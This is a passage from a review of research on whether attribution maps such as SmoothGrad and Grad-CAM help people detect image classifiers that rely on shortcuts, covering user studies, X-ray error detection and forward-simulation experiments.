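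### Why background blur defeats the maps

With the blurred background, known-signal scores were only 0.13 to 0.35 across all four methods and three tasks. The flawed models relied on the blur as strongly as others relied on the tag, since all had to pass the same 0.85 threshold, but their maps did not show this reliance.

If maps mostly follow edges, as Clark and colleagues found, this is what one would expect. A tag adds sharp edges to an image, while a blur removes them. The blurred region is left with little for the map to pick out, and the highlights go to the hand or the dog. (Some of the drop may come from SSIM itself, because a speckled map spread over a large background would not look much like a solid ideal map even if it were in the right place.)

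Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a similar weakness with a stricter design. They assigned labels to bird photographs at random, then altered part of each photograph in one class by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding pixel noise or a watermark. Nothing else predicted the label, so a network with near-perfect accuracy had to be using the altered region, and nearly all the attribution should have fallen there. None of the five methods they tested consistently put it there. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of its attribution inside it, compared with the 40% expected from random scatter.

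A model's reliance on blur would be hard to detect even with a perfect map. A map shows where the evidence is, but the overseer has to work out what it is. If the map highlights the whole background behind a dog, the model might be using the grass, the colour, the lighting or the blur, and the map would look the same in each case.

### The cause-for-concern scores

An overseer may never see an image that contains the shortcut. For example, an engineer might check the bone-age model only on X-rays from a hospital that doesn't use tags. The cause-for-concern measure simulates this situation, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut.

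Their scores support that reading for Guided Backprop, but not obviously for the other three methods. By the researchers' definition, a high score means that the map is unlikely to alert anyone. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps scored 0.32 to 0.42, which is at or barely above what the researchers call weak similarity. So with these methods, the flawed and sound models gave visibly different maps even when the image had no tag.

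But an overseer with only one model would struggle to use that difference, because she has no sound version of the model to compare it with. Even with one, she would need to know how much the maps of two sound models differ, because networks that start from different random parameters produce different maps. Adebayo and colleagues report no such baseline. The closest figures come from Arun and colleagues, who trained the same architecture twice on the same chest X-rays. The SmoothGrad maps from the two networks had an average SSIM of only 0.176 on the collapsed-lung dataset and 0.270 on the pneumonia dataset.

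Those figures are lower than the 0.33 to 0.41 that Adebayo and colleagues found when comparing SmoothGrad maps from flawed and sound models. The images and networks were different, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they make it quite possible that the flaw added nothing to the ordinary variation between networks. The proof by Binder and colleagues also supports this, since noisy maps get low SSIM scores whatever the models have learned.

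A flawed network's map may also show nothing suspicious. The tag marks only the pre-puberty group, so the network still has to use the bones to sort untagged hands into the other four groups, as a sound network does. It could also treat the missing tag as evidence that a child is not in the pre-puberty group, since models can use the absence of a feature, as Zhou and colleagues point out. In that case, the map could at most highlight an empty corner of the image.

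Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps on images that contain the suspected shortcut, for the class that the shortcut predicts. But an engineer who knows enough to do this can test the suspicion directly, without a map, by pasting the tag onto ordinary images and counting how often the output changes, which is the spurious score. Maps were supposed to help with shortcuts nobody has thought of yet, and Adebayo and colleagues went on to test that with 200 people.

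### Can a machine read what a person cannot?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that low or high similarity is the wrong thing to measure. Two maps can look nearly identical and still differ in some small, consistent way that gives the flaw away. In a toy example, they made up "ideal" heatmaps that exposed a flawed model whenever possible, and others that were pure noise. The cause-for-concern measure gave 0.991 for the first and 0.996 for the second, so it could hardly tell a perfect method from a worthless one. (Noise can score this high because SSIM contains constants that push it towards 1 when the values in the maps vary little. This is another reason for caution in comparing SSIM scores from different papers.)

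Their alternative is to train a second classifier to do the overseer's job. The images were simple computer-generated shapes, and the shortcuts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole picture. For each shortcut, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models. They trained the second classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind, labelled "flawed" or "sound", and tested it on maps from the remaining 60. The score is its accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

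With Integrated Gradients maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and 99% to 100% of the time on pictures of three-dimensional ones. The cause-for-concern scores in these experiments were all above 0.8, which would ordinarily count as "no warning". More surprisingly, on pictures that did not contain the shortcut and did not belong to the class it predicted, the classifier was still right 59% to 69% of the time for flat shapes and at least 98% of the time for three-dimensional ones. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would let a person identify a flawed model.

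This is good evidence that maps can carry information about a shortcut that is absent from the image, but much weaker evidence that they can expose an unknown shortcut. The second classifier was trained on labelled maps from 140 models, half of which had exactly the flaw it was meant to detect. An overseer who is new to a model has no such collection. Anyone who could build one would have to know the shortcut already, and could then test for it by adding it to some images. The experiments did not test whether a classifier trained on stripes and squares can recognise a model that relies on a hospital tag, which would be more useful to know. It is also unclear whether the near-perfect results on computer-generated shapes would carry over to X-rays.

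### Maps as a warning of a single wrong output

An overseer checking one prediction needs the map to indicate whether that prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether maps do this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on chest X-rays from the NIH, one convolutional and one a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches). They tested both on X-rays from the NIH, from Stanford Hospital and from two Hanoi hospitals that they treated as one site. Each model produced 303,768 decisions, each about whether one X-ray showed one possible finding, such as pneumonia.

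The main analysis covers the cases in which a model reported a finding. Between 47% and 66% of these reports were false positives, depending on the model and the site, so there were many errors that a map could have revealed.

The researchers summarised each map with a number they call anatomical enrichment. They outlined the region of the X-ray that contains the lungs and heart, with a small margin around it, and calculated

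enrichment = (share of the attribution inside the region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the region covers 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1, and a map focused on a marker in the corner scores below 1. The score is based on the same rule that overseers are supposed to apply by eye: a model that relies on areas outside the chest is probably wrong.

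The comparison signal was the model's confidence, measured as the margin between its score for a finding and the threshold for reporting it. This signal requires no map and no extra computation. The table shows how well each signal separated the convolutional network's correct reports from its false ones, using Grad-CAM maps.

| Site | AUC of enrichment | AUC of confidence margin |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
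| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

For the transformer, enrichment had an AUC between 0.522 and 0.536, and confidence had an AUC of at least 0.646. Confidence is a modest signal, since an AUC of 0.685 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7, but it outperformed the maps in every case. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reports were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%.

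Even a weak signal can be useful if it adds new information, so the researchers tested whether enrichment improved an error detector built from two confidence measures. These were the confidence margin and how much the output changed when the X-ray was mirrored. They fitted the detector with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then tested both versions on the remaining data. Adding enrichment never raised the AUC by more than 0.005. Because there were so many decisions, the confidence intervals were narrow enough to rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site. Most null results in this field cannot exclude a useful effect, but this one nearly does for enrichment.

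For the convolutional network in Hanoi, adding enrichment made the detector worse. At the NIH, among reports made with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps were more likely to accompany correct reports. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from the different mix of findings at each site, because enrichment was close to chance at both when they looked at one finding at a time. Label quality may also have contributed. The NIH labels were extracted from written reports by software, and some "false positives" there were probably real findings that the labels missed. A hospital that adopted a rule about maps from another site could not know in advance which direction applied.

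The maps had passed the randomization check, so they depended on what the networks had learned, but they gave almost no indication of whether a report was correct. The median enrichment of the convolutional network's maps was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and false reports. The likely reason is that a confident false positive for pneumonia usually comes from something in the lungs that resembles pneumonia.

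Missed findings were a partial exception. When the researchers refitted the detector with labelled cases from Stanford, enrichment raised its AUC for missed findings by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. The detector fitted at the NIH got almost none of this benefit, so a hospital would need its own labelled cases to get it.

Enrichment is only one crude way to summarize a map. It treats a highlight on a chest drain, on the healthy lung and on the diseased lung as equally good, and a radiologist would not. She might notice, for example, that the model has reported fluid on the left while the map highlights the right. But if she treated every misplaced highlight as a sign of error, she would also question many correct reports. Among the Stanford findings that the convolutional network correctly reported and that radiologists had outlined, the brightest point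 of the map fell inside the outline 68.7% of the time, so she would have questioned nearly a third of those reports. For the transformer, she would have questioned about 85%. The number of false reports she would have caught is unknown, because Chapagai and colleagues did not show the maps to any readers.

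## Whether people reject a flawed model

The most direct test of attribution maps as an oversight tool is to show people a classifier's outputs and maps and ask whether they would approve it for use. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps and found only two that asked participants whether they would recommend the model. Adebayo and colleagues ran both, in 2020 and 2022, and concluded each time that people with maps did not reliably reject a model that used a shortcut. The ratings they collected are somewhat more favorable to the maps than that conclusion suggests. But neither study settles the question, and a recommendation is a poor measure of whether someone has found a flaw.

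### Quality testers for a dog classifier

For the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some machine learning experience. Participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The models they tested were neural networks that sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. After reading a short guide to the breeds, participants saw pictures of four breeds at a time, with the model's prediction and an attribution map for each picture. They rated whether the model was ready to be sold to customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also gave a reason, either picking one of four prepared answers or writing their own. Each person answered 21 such questions, plus a repeated one as an attention check.

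The study had five conditions. The first used a sound model. The second used a model that relied on the background, because the researchers had replaced the background of every training photograph so that beagles always stood in a canyon, Great Pyrenees in snow and Chihuahuas against a blue sky. They tested this model on photographs with the same pairings. The third model had been trained on random labels, and the fourth had random numbers in its final layer. In the fifth condition, the sound model had to classify breeds it had no label for.

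The maps were made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, or Integrated Gradients. The table gives the median recommendation for the sound model and the shortcut model, with the mean in brackets.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Background shortcut | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

People shown gradient or SmoothGrad maps clearly distinguished the sound model from the flawed one. With gradient maps, the mean recommendation on a five-point scale was 3.88 for the sound model and 2.35 for the flawed one. If a low recommendation counts as suspicion, these means imply an AUC of at least about 0.65. The minimum for SmoothGrad is about 0.70. With Integrated Gradients, the flawed model got a slightly higher mean rating than the sound one.

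Adebayo and colleagues put more weight on the spread of the ratings. Some participants still recommended the shortcut model, and the group did not reject it as firmly as the models with other flaws. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that participants "fail to identify defective models using attributions", which overstates the result for this condition, at least for two of the three kinds of map.

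When giving reasons for their decisions about the sound model, 30% of participants with gradient maps and 40% with SmoothGrad said the map highlighted the part of the image they expected. For the shortcut model, a majority with each kind of map said it did not. Most people therefore seem to have noticed that the highlights were in an unexpected place, but some did not treat this as a reason to reject the model. The prepared answer did not mention the background, so it is unclear how many had worked out what the model was using.

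### Wrong predictions are easier to spot than odd maps

Participants firmly rejected the models with the other flaws, and they mostly said that they did so because of the predictions. For the network trained on random labels, the paper reports medians of 1, 2 and 1 for gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. (The 2 must be a slip if the mean of 1.31 given for SmoothGrad in the appendix is right, since a median of 2 needs a mean of at least 1.5.)

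This is not surprising, because a ten-breed classifier with a random final layer will be right about one time in ten, and a classifier can never correctly name a breed that isn't on its list. Anyone who can recognise the breeds will see that such a model is broken, with or without a map. These conditions show that people use wrong predictions when they have them, but they provide little evidence about what people can do with a map when the predictions look fine, which is when an overseer would most need one.

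The way the researchers asked for reasons may also have understated the maps' role. A conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that participants could select only one reason. Someone who noticed both a wrong breed and a strange map would probably have picked the wrong breed, because it is more obvious. Participants could have written "both" in the free-text box, but that takes more effort. The reviewer suggested asking only about correct predictions. The shortcut condition probably came close to this, since every dog stood in front of the background that the model had learned to associate with its breed. Participants also cited the map most often in this condition.

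Adebayo and colleagues add that participants may have relied on predictions because they knew something about dogs. It is unclear what people would do in a field they know nothing about. An engineer who can't judge the age of a hand from an X-ray can't easily tell that a prediction is wrong. She might pay more attention to the map, but she would also be worse at judging whether its highlights made sense.

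### Was there a group without maps?

Participants in the 2020 study saw a map in every condition, so we don't know how they would have rated the same models from the photographs and predictions alone. The paper's "control condition" refers to the sound model, which was also shown with maps.

The photographs themselves may have revealed the shortcut. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) criticise another dataset in which researchers had pasted dogs and other objects onto new backgrounds, arguing that the pictures are so obviously fake that participants can easily guess that the background matters. A tester who saw a terrier pasted onto a bamboo forest might have become suspicious without looking at the map.

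If odd-looking photographs alone had made people reject the shortcut model, its ratings should have been low with all three kinds of map. They were low with gradient and SmoothGrad maps but not with Integrated Gradients, so the first two probably contributed something. But participants gave even the sound model poor ratings with Integrated Gradients, perhaps because they found those maps hard to read. The confusing maps may have distracted them from the odd photographs, which they would otherwise have used as a clue. A group without maps would have shown whether the photographs alone were enough.

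### Told and not told

Adebayo and colleagues added such a group in 2022. They also accounted for the fact that an overseer usually doesn't know what flaw to look for. They randomly assigned 200 participants either to a group explicitly told about possible shortcuts or to a blinded group. The participants included 51 machine-learning researchers and practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5 and gave a reason.

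Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with an explanation from SmoothGrad, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), or influence functions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as pictures containing a hospital tag. Influence functions estimate how much each training image affected the model's error on a given test image, and rank the training images by that estimate.

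The table gives the median recommendations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The researchers compared the mean rating for each explanation with the mean for predictions alone.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
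| Influence functions | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that blinded participants did not conclusively reject the flawed models with any of the explanations, and that among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only the TCAV group did. This matches the median ratings. A rating of 3 means "maybe", and a hospital whose reviewer answers "maybe" might well install the model.

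The researchers say a working explanation should make people less likely to recommend a model that relies on a shortcut, which is a less strict test than rejection. SmoothGrad passed this test with blinded participants. Their median rating for the flawed model was 3, compared with 4 for the group without explanations, and the difference in means was significant. Their median for the sound model was 4, the same as without explanations. The maps may therefore have improved people's judgements, though not enough for them to reject the flawed model.

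Influence functions lowered the blinded median for the flawed model by just as much, from 4 to 3, but they also lowered it from 4 to 3 for the sound model. This looks like a change in criterion, with people becoming more suspicious of every model. If the study had included only flawed models, the two explanations would have seemed equally useful.

TCAV's apparent success may only reflect stricter ratings from the group that used it. Among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, the TCAV group gave the flawed model a 2 and the sound model a 3, while the SmoothGrad group gave them a 3 and a 4. Both groups therefore rated the flawed model one point below the sound one. TCAV is also limited in practice because someone has to think of a concept before they can test the model for it.

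Participants who knew about possible shortcuts but saw only predictions unexpectedly gave the flawed model a higher median rating (4) than the sound one (3). This could be chance, or a shortcut may make a model look especially accurate on images that contain it. A warning without an explanation did not help people pick out the flawed model.

### What the medians leave out

These comparisons all rest on medians, which are a poor measure of how well a group told the models apart. Medians of 4 for the sound model and 3 for the flawed one are compatible with any AUC from about 0.25 to 1. Medians of 4 for both models, as in the blinded group without explanations, are compatible with any AUC from about 0.125 to 0.875. So the group without explanations could have told the models apart better than the group with SmoothGrad.

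The next table shows how this could happen without very odd ratings. The numbers are invented but reproduce the medians of the two blinded groups. Each column gives the percentage of participants who chose each rating.

| Recommendation | No explanation, sound | No explanation, flawed | SmoothGrad, sound | SmoothGrad, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 14 | 19 |
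| 3 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 |
| 4 | 40 | 38 | 37 | 29 |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose that a rating of 3 or below counts as flagging the model. Without explanations, participants flag the flawed model 47% of the time and the sound one 35% of the time. With SmoothGrad, both rates rise by 12 percentage points, to 59% and 47%. The AUC is 0.59 without explanations and 0.57 with SmoothGrad, so in this example the maps make people more cautious without helping them tell the flawed model from the sound one. The median moved for the flawed model only because its ratings were already close to the boundary between 3 and 4.

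With the real percentages for each group, anyone could repeat this calculation at every cut-off and draw two ROC curves. The curves would show whether SmoothGrad helped people tell flawed models from normal ones or only changed how readily they rejected any model. The paper's appendix has box plots of the ratings, but these show quartiles, not how many people chose each rating.

Blinded participants with SmoothGrad had the same median for the sound model as those without explanations, yet the paper marks this result with asterisks as significant, so the two means must have differed. If SmoothGrad raised the sound model's mean while lowering the flawed model's, people were almost certainly better at telling the two models apart. If it lowered both, as in the invented example, they may only have become more cautious. The paper gives medians for these groups but not means, so the direction of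 the difference is unknown.

The results from participants who were told to look for shortcuts are a little more encouraging. With SmoothGrad, their median rating was one point higher for the sound model and one point lower for the flawed model than without explanations. General caution would have lowered both ratings, so it can't explain this pattern. But only the rise for the sound model was significant, and maps are supposed to help people who don't already know to look for shortcuts.

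### Ratings can move without detection

Even a clear difference from the group without explanations would not show that people had used the content of the maps, because they might have reacted to the mere presence of an explanation. Ruling this out requires a placebo map, which is a heatmap that carries no information about the model. Neither study by Adebayo and colleagues included one.

A recent experiment on a different kind of model suggests that this concern is real. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts who will pass the American bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

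The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note on where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this, along with profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. All the extra information was correct, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair.

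Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Their mean trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group that saw the least. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people who saw the least raised a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups. No participant fully described how the model worked.

The experiment included no sound model, so it can't show whether the irrelevant information changed people's ability to tell flawed models from sound ones or only their willingness to accept any model. It also did not use attribution maps, but it does show that irrelevant information can change how people rate a model. Ratings went up in this experiment, whereas SmoothGrad lowered them for the flawed dog classifiers. An uninformative heatmap might raise or lower ratings, because a speckled map could look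 scientific to some people and put others off.

### Seeing the flaw and passing the model anyway

Even with a placebo map and full rating distributions, a recommendation may not show whether someone detected a flaw, because people may recommend a model they know is flawed. Sixt and colleagues considered asking participants whether a model was fit for deployment, and found in pilot studies that people judged a model fit even when they knew it was biased. These participants' ratings would have counted as misses, although they had detected the flaw.

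This probably happened in the husky study as well, where more students named snow after seeing the explanations than distrusted the classifier.

The share of people who reject a flawed model depends on how many notice the flaw and on how many of those object to it:

share who reject = (share who notice × share of these who object) + (share who do not notice × share of these who reject anyway)

Suppose that 70% of participants notice a background shortcut and half of them reject the model because of it, while 20% of those who don't notice it reject the model for some other reason. In total, 41% reject the model. The total would be about the same if only 26% noticed the shortcut and all of them rejected the model because of it, with the same 20% rejection rate among everyone else. A better map would help in the second case, but in the first, most participants already notice the shortcut and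 need to learn why it is dangerous.

Signal detection theory doesn't solve this problem by itself. It separates discriminability (d′) from a general readiness to flag models, but tolerance for one particular flaw lowers only the hit rate, which lowers d′. If people also reject 20% of sound models, the first group's apparent d′ is 0.61, but it would have been 1.55 if everyone in the group who noticed the shortcut had objected. An experimenter could easily conclude from the lower figure that the map hadn't revealed the flaw.

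The two dog studies gave people some reason to tolerate a flawed model. In the 2020 study, the shortcut model was probably right about most of the photographs participants saw. A tester might have noticed that it used the background and still thought customers would be happy with it. Mistaking a beagle for a boxer does little harm, whereas a radiologist who found that a pneumonia detector relied on a hospital tag would presumably be less forgiving. Someone might also have marked down a sound model because they expected a commercial product to be more accurate.

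Recommendations are arguably still worth using because they measure the overseer's final decision, and oversight is meant to stop bad models from going into use. An overseer who spots a dangerous shortcut and approves the model has failed just as much as one who never saw it. If maps improved recommendations, we would not need to know exactly how. But when people do not firmly reject a flawed model, as Adebayo and colleagues reported in both studies, we can't tell from the recommendation whether they overlooked the evidence, misread it or decided that it didn't matter.

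Researchers can distinguish understanding of a model from tolerance of its bias by asking about each separately. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) used different questions to measure how well people understood a biased model, how biased they thought it was and how much they trusted it. Participants could also say that they approved of the model even though its decisions would not benefit them. Those who understood the model better tended to trust it less, so tolerance did not cancel out the effect of understanding in that study. Sixt and colleagues asked participants which features of an image were relevant to the model instead of asking about deployment. The right answer about relevant features does not depend on how much bias a person will accept.

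## Whether people can work out what a model relies on

People may approve a model they know to be flawed, so several experiments test what participants know about the model instead of asking whether they would approve it. In forward simulation, participants predict a model's output on new inputs. Someone who realises that a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves should predict that it will label a husky in snow as a wolf. In other experiments, participants identify the features a model uses or judge which of two models is more likely to be right about an image.

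### Predicting the model's outputs

The best evidence for attribution maps comes from a forward-simulation experiment by Colin and colleagues. They collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the data from 723 who passed a practice task, a quiz on the instructions and attention checks.

Each participant studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on seven new images. They did this three times. One group saw only the images and outputs. Six groups also saw an attribution map with each image they studied, made by a different method for each group. An eighth group saw a placebo map, which highlighted the most eye-catching parts of each image without using the model. Nobody saw maps during the tests, because a map can give away the output without teaching anyone how the model works.

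Colin and colleagues score each method by its Utility-K:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's output on a new image x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of someone who has studied K images with maps, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of someone who has studied the same images without maps. The score is one group's accuracy divided by the other's, so a score of 1 means that the maps made no difference. An overall Utility score combines the results of the three tests.

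The experiment had three scenarios, each with its own participants. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, as in the original husky study. In the second, a classifier used fine details such as veins and leaf margins to sort leaves from two plant families that look alike to a non-expert. The third used a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the dogs and foxes, the classifier misclassified half of the images shown, so a participant who named the right animal every time would score 50%.

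The table gives each group's accuracy, averaged over the three tests. An asterisk marks a significant gain over the group without maps.

| Shown with the training images | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Placebo map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85%* | 60% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83%* | 59% |
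| SmoothGrad | 74%* | 85%* | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75%* | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82%* | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM had a Utility of 1.34 in the husky scenario. Most of the gain came within the first five training images, after which the Grad-CAM group scored 78% and the group without maps scored 56%. SmoothGrad also helped, as did Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes.

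The placebo group did slightly worse than the group without maps on dogs and foxes, with Utility scores of 0.95 and 0.94. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Differences of three or four percentage points are weak evidence for that, especially as the placebo group did slightly better on leaves (1.02). Comparing the placebo with the real maps is more informative. In the husky scenario, the Grad-CAM group beat the placebo group by 24 points, so the benefit came from what the maps showed and not just from having something extra to look at.

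The placebo also helps with a concern Clark and colleagues raise about other apparent successes of attribution maps. Brain lesions often stand out on a scan, so a map may highlight a lesion because it is conspicuous and not because the model uses it. In the husky experiment, maps that highlighted only conspicuous things did not help.

The best method depended on the feature. Plain gradient maps were among the least useful for detecting a model's reliance on snow but among the most useful for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that speckled gradient maps break up large regions such as a snowy background, while coarse Grad-CAM maps blur fine details such as leaf veins. An overseer would therefore have to know roughly what the flaw looks like to choose the right kind of map.

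### Why no map helped with the foxes

Colin and colleagues first checked whether the fox maps were less accurate. They used standard measures of faithfulness, blanking out the highlighted pixels and recording how far the model's score fell. The fox maps were no less faithful than the others. Across the husky and leaf scenarios, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful to people.

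Their preferred explanation is that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, which is also a problem with blurred backgrounds. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the participant cannot tell whether the model uses their length, shape or colour.

To test this, the researchers cut out the highlighted regions for each class and measured how similar they looked. The similarity score was at least 0.378 with every method for foxes and never above 0.309 for dogs. The researchers suggest that maps stop being useful above some level of similarity. But Integrated Gradients significantly helped people on leaves, where its score was 0.411, higher than its score on foxes. The explanation is plausible but not well tested, because there were only three scenarios and they also differed in their models and subjects.

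Fel (2024), one of the experiment's two lead researchers, concludes in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* that the maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones.

Two later studies applied the same test to concept explanations, which group patches from many images into recurring visual patterns and show people examples of each pattern. *CRAFT* (2022) reports that its method beat every attribution map on dogs and leaves, and that again nothing helped on foxes. But its figures for the group without maps are identical to Colin and colleagues', so it apparently compared new participants with people tested earlier.

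For *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recruited new participants for every group and analysed data from 465 people. This time CRAFT's explanations had a Utility of 0.89 on dogs, worse than no explanation, while their own method scored 1.25. On foxes, their group without explanations was right 86% of the time, compared with 60% in the original experiment. The baseline can evidently change a lot between runs, which makes Utility scores from different experiments hard to compare. Neither study retested Grad-CAM, so the evidence for its 20-point gain in the husky scenario still comes from a group of about 30 people.

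### Finding two hidden biases

In forward simulation, people can sometimes predict a model's output well without being able to say what the model uses. Sixt and colleagues asked people directly which features were relevant. They used computer-generated pictures of two abstract animals, from a dataset called Two4Two, so that they would know the right answers. Each animal has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. One pair of legs points inwards in a "Peeky" and outwards in a "Stretchy".

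A number from 0 to 1 sets the position of these legs. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so legs with values between 0.48 and 0.52 could belong to either class. The researchers built in a colour bias by making Stretchies in that range more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue, so a network could improve its accuracy by using colour. They also built in a shape bias by making the blocks mostly cubic in obvious Peekies and mostly round in obvious Stretchies. Shape was random in the ambiguous range, so it gave the network no information beyond what the legs provided.

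The researchers then measured how much the network relied on each attribute. They changed only that attribute in a picture and recorded how the network's score changed. They calculated R², the share of the variation in the score that a straight-line effect of the attribute explains. If changing an attribute moves the score up and down at random, R² is close to 0.

For the main study, the researchers collected answers from 240 people and analysed those of 192. Each person saw one kind of explanation. One group saw the simplest kind, a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the model's output into five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step to move the model's output towards the other class. The third group saw concept explanations, which highlight the relevant regions of example pictures. Everyone then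 marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model.

| Attribute | Outputs that flipped | R² | Right answers: grid | Right answers: counterfactuals | Right answers: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 41.7% | 0.93 | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour (relevant) | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 0.01 | 96% | 79% | 19% |
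| Posture (irrelevant) | 3.6%, for bending | 0.00 | 70% | 71% | 32% |

Users of the plain grid got 80.8% of the answers right, which was not significantly different from the 84.5% for users of counterfactuals. Users of concepts got only 32.2% right, though guessing would give 50%, and 81% of them wrongly thought the background was relevant. The explanations may be partly to blame, because the concepts correlated only weakly with the model's output.

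The answers can also be scored as signal detection, where calling the legs, colour or shape relevant is a hit and calling the background or posture relevant is a false alarm. The pooled d′ is about 1.8 for the grid, 2.0 for counterfactuals and −1.0 for concepts. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but also made them more willing to call features relevant. About a fifth of the people shown counterfactuals wrongly picked the background, compared with 4% of those shown the grid. The counterfactual alterations had slightly changed the background colour, and some participants noticed.

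Colour influenced the model more than shape did, yet far fewer grid users found it. Many participants expected a relevant feature to fit every picture, so they dismissed colour when they saw a blue Stretchy. In an earlier trial of the grid with 43 people, 86% recognised that the legs mattered, 74% found the shape bias and 49% found the colour bias. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) had piloted a larger grid with 30 people and a different pair of biases. There, 83% identified the position of the limbs, 43% the colour bias and 47% a bias in how the animals were rotated.

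The study counted posture as irrelevant, which is debatable. Bending the animal flipped the model's output almost as often as changing the block shape did, though in no consistent direction, so the about 30% of grid and counterfactual users who called posture relevant were not entirely wrong.

Sixt and colleagues did not test ordinary attribution maps, so their study is not direct evidence that such maps fail. But they designed the animals to be hard for maps. Colour and shape are properties of the same blocks, so even a perfect map would highlight the same blocks whether a model used colour or shape. Leg position is a relation between the legs and the spine, and highlighting both does not show that relation. The concept explanations also highlighted regions, so they had the same limitation. One participant complained that the highlighted animal "could be because of color, shape or rotation".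 A grid avoids the problem because it lets people compare whole pictures.

### A map that gives away the answer

Im, Andreas and Zhou tested whether existing maps fail only because of their poor quality, using an artificial "oracle" map designed to point to the right answer (*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, 2023).

Their participants had some experience with machine learning and did two tasks. In the first, they compared two models that were meant to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained one on mislabelled images, so it actually detected cars, vans and trucks. After studying 32 examples, participants chose which model to use in different settings and which was more likely to be right about each of 12 images. In the second task, they predicted whether a model's output would change when part of an image was blurred.

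Some groups saw maps only with the 32 examples, while others also saw them with the questions. In the first task, if a model detected a train or bus, its oracle map highlighted a vehicle if there was one; otherwise it highlighted some other object. If the two models agreed, the more confident model's map had a brighter highlight. The difference between the two maps always revealed the answer, but participants had to work out the rule themselves.

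| Maps shown | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% ± 10 | 57% ± 12 |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80% ± 9 | 65% ± 12 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 69% ± 9 | 63% ± 10 |
| Oracle, examples only | 72% ± 9 | 54% ± 12 |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 49% ± 10 | 63% ± 11 |
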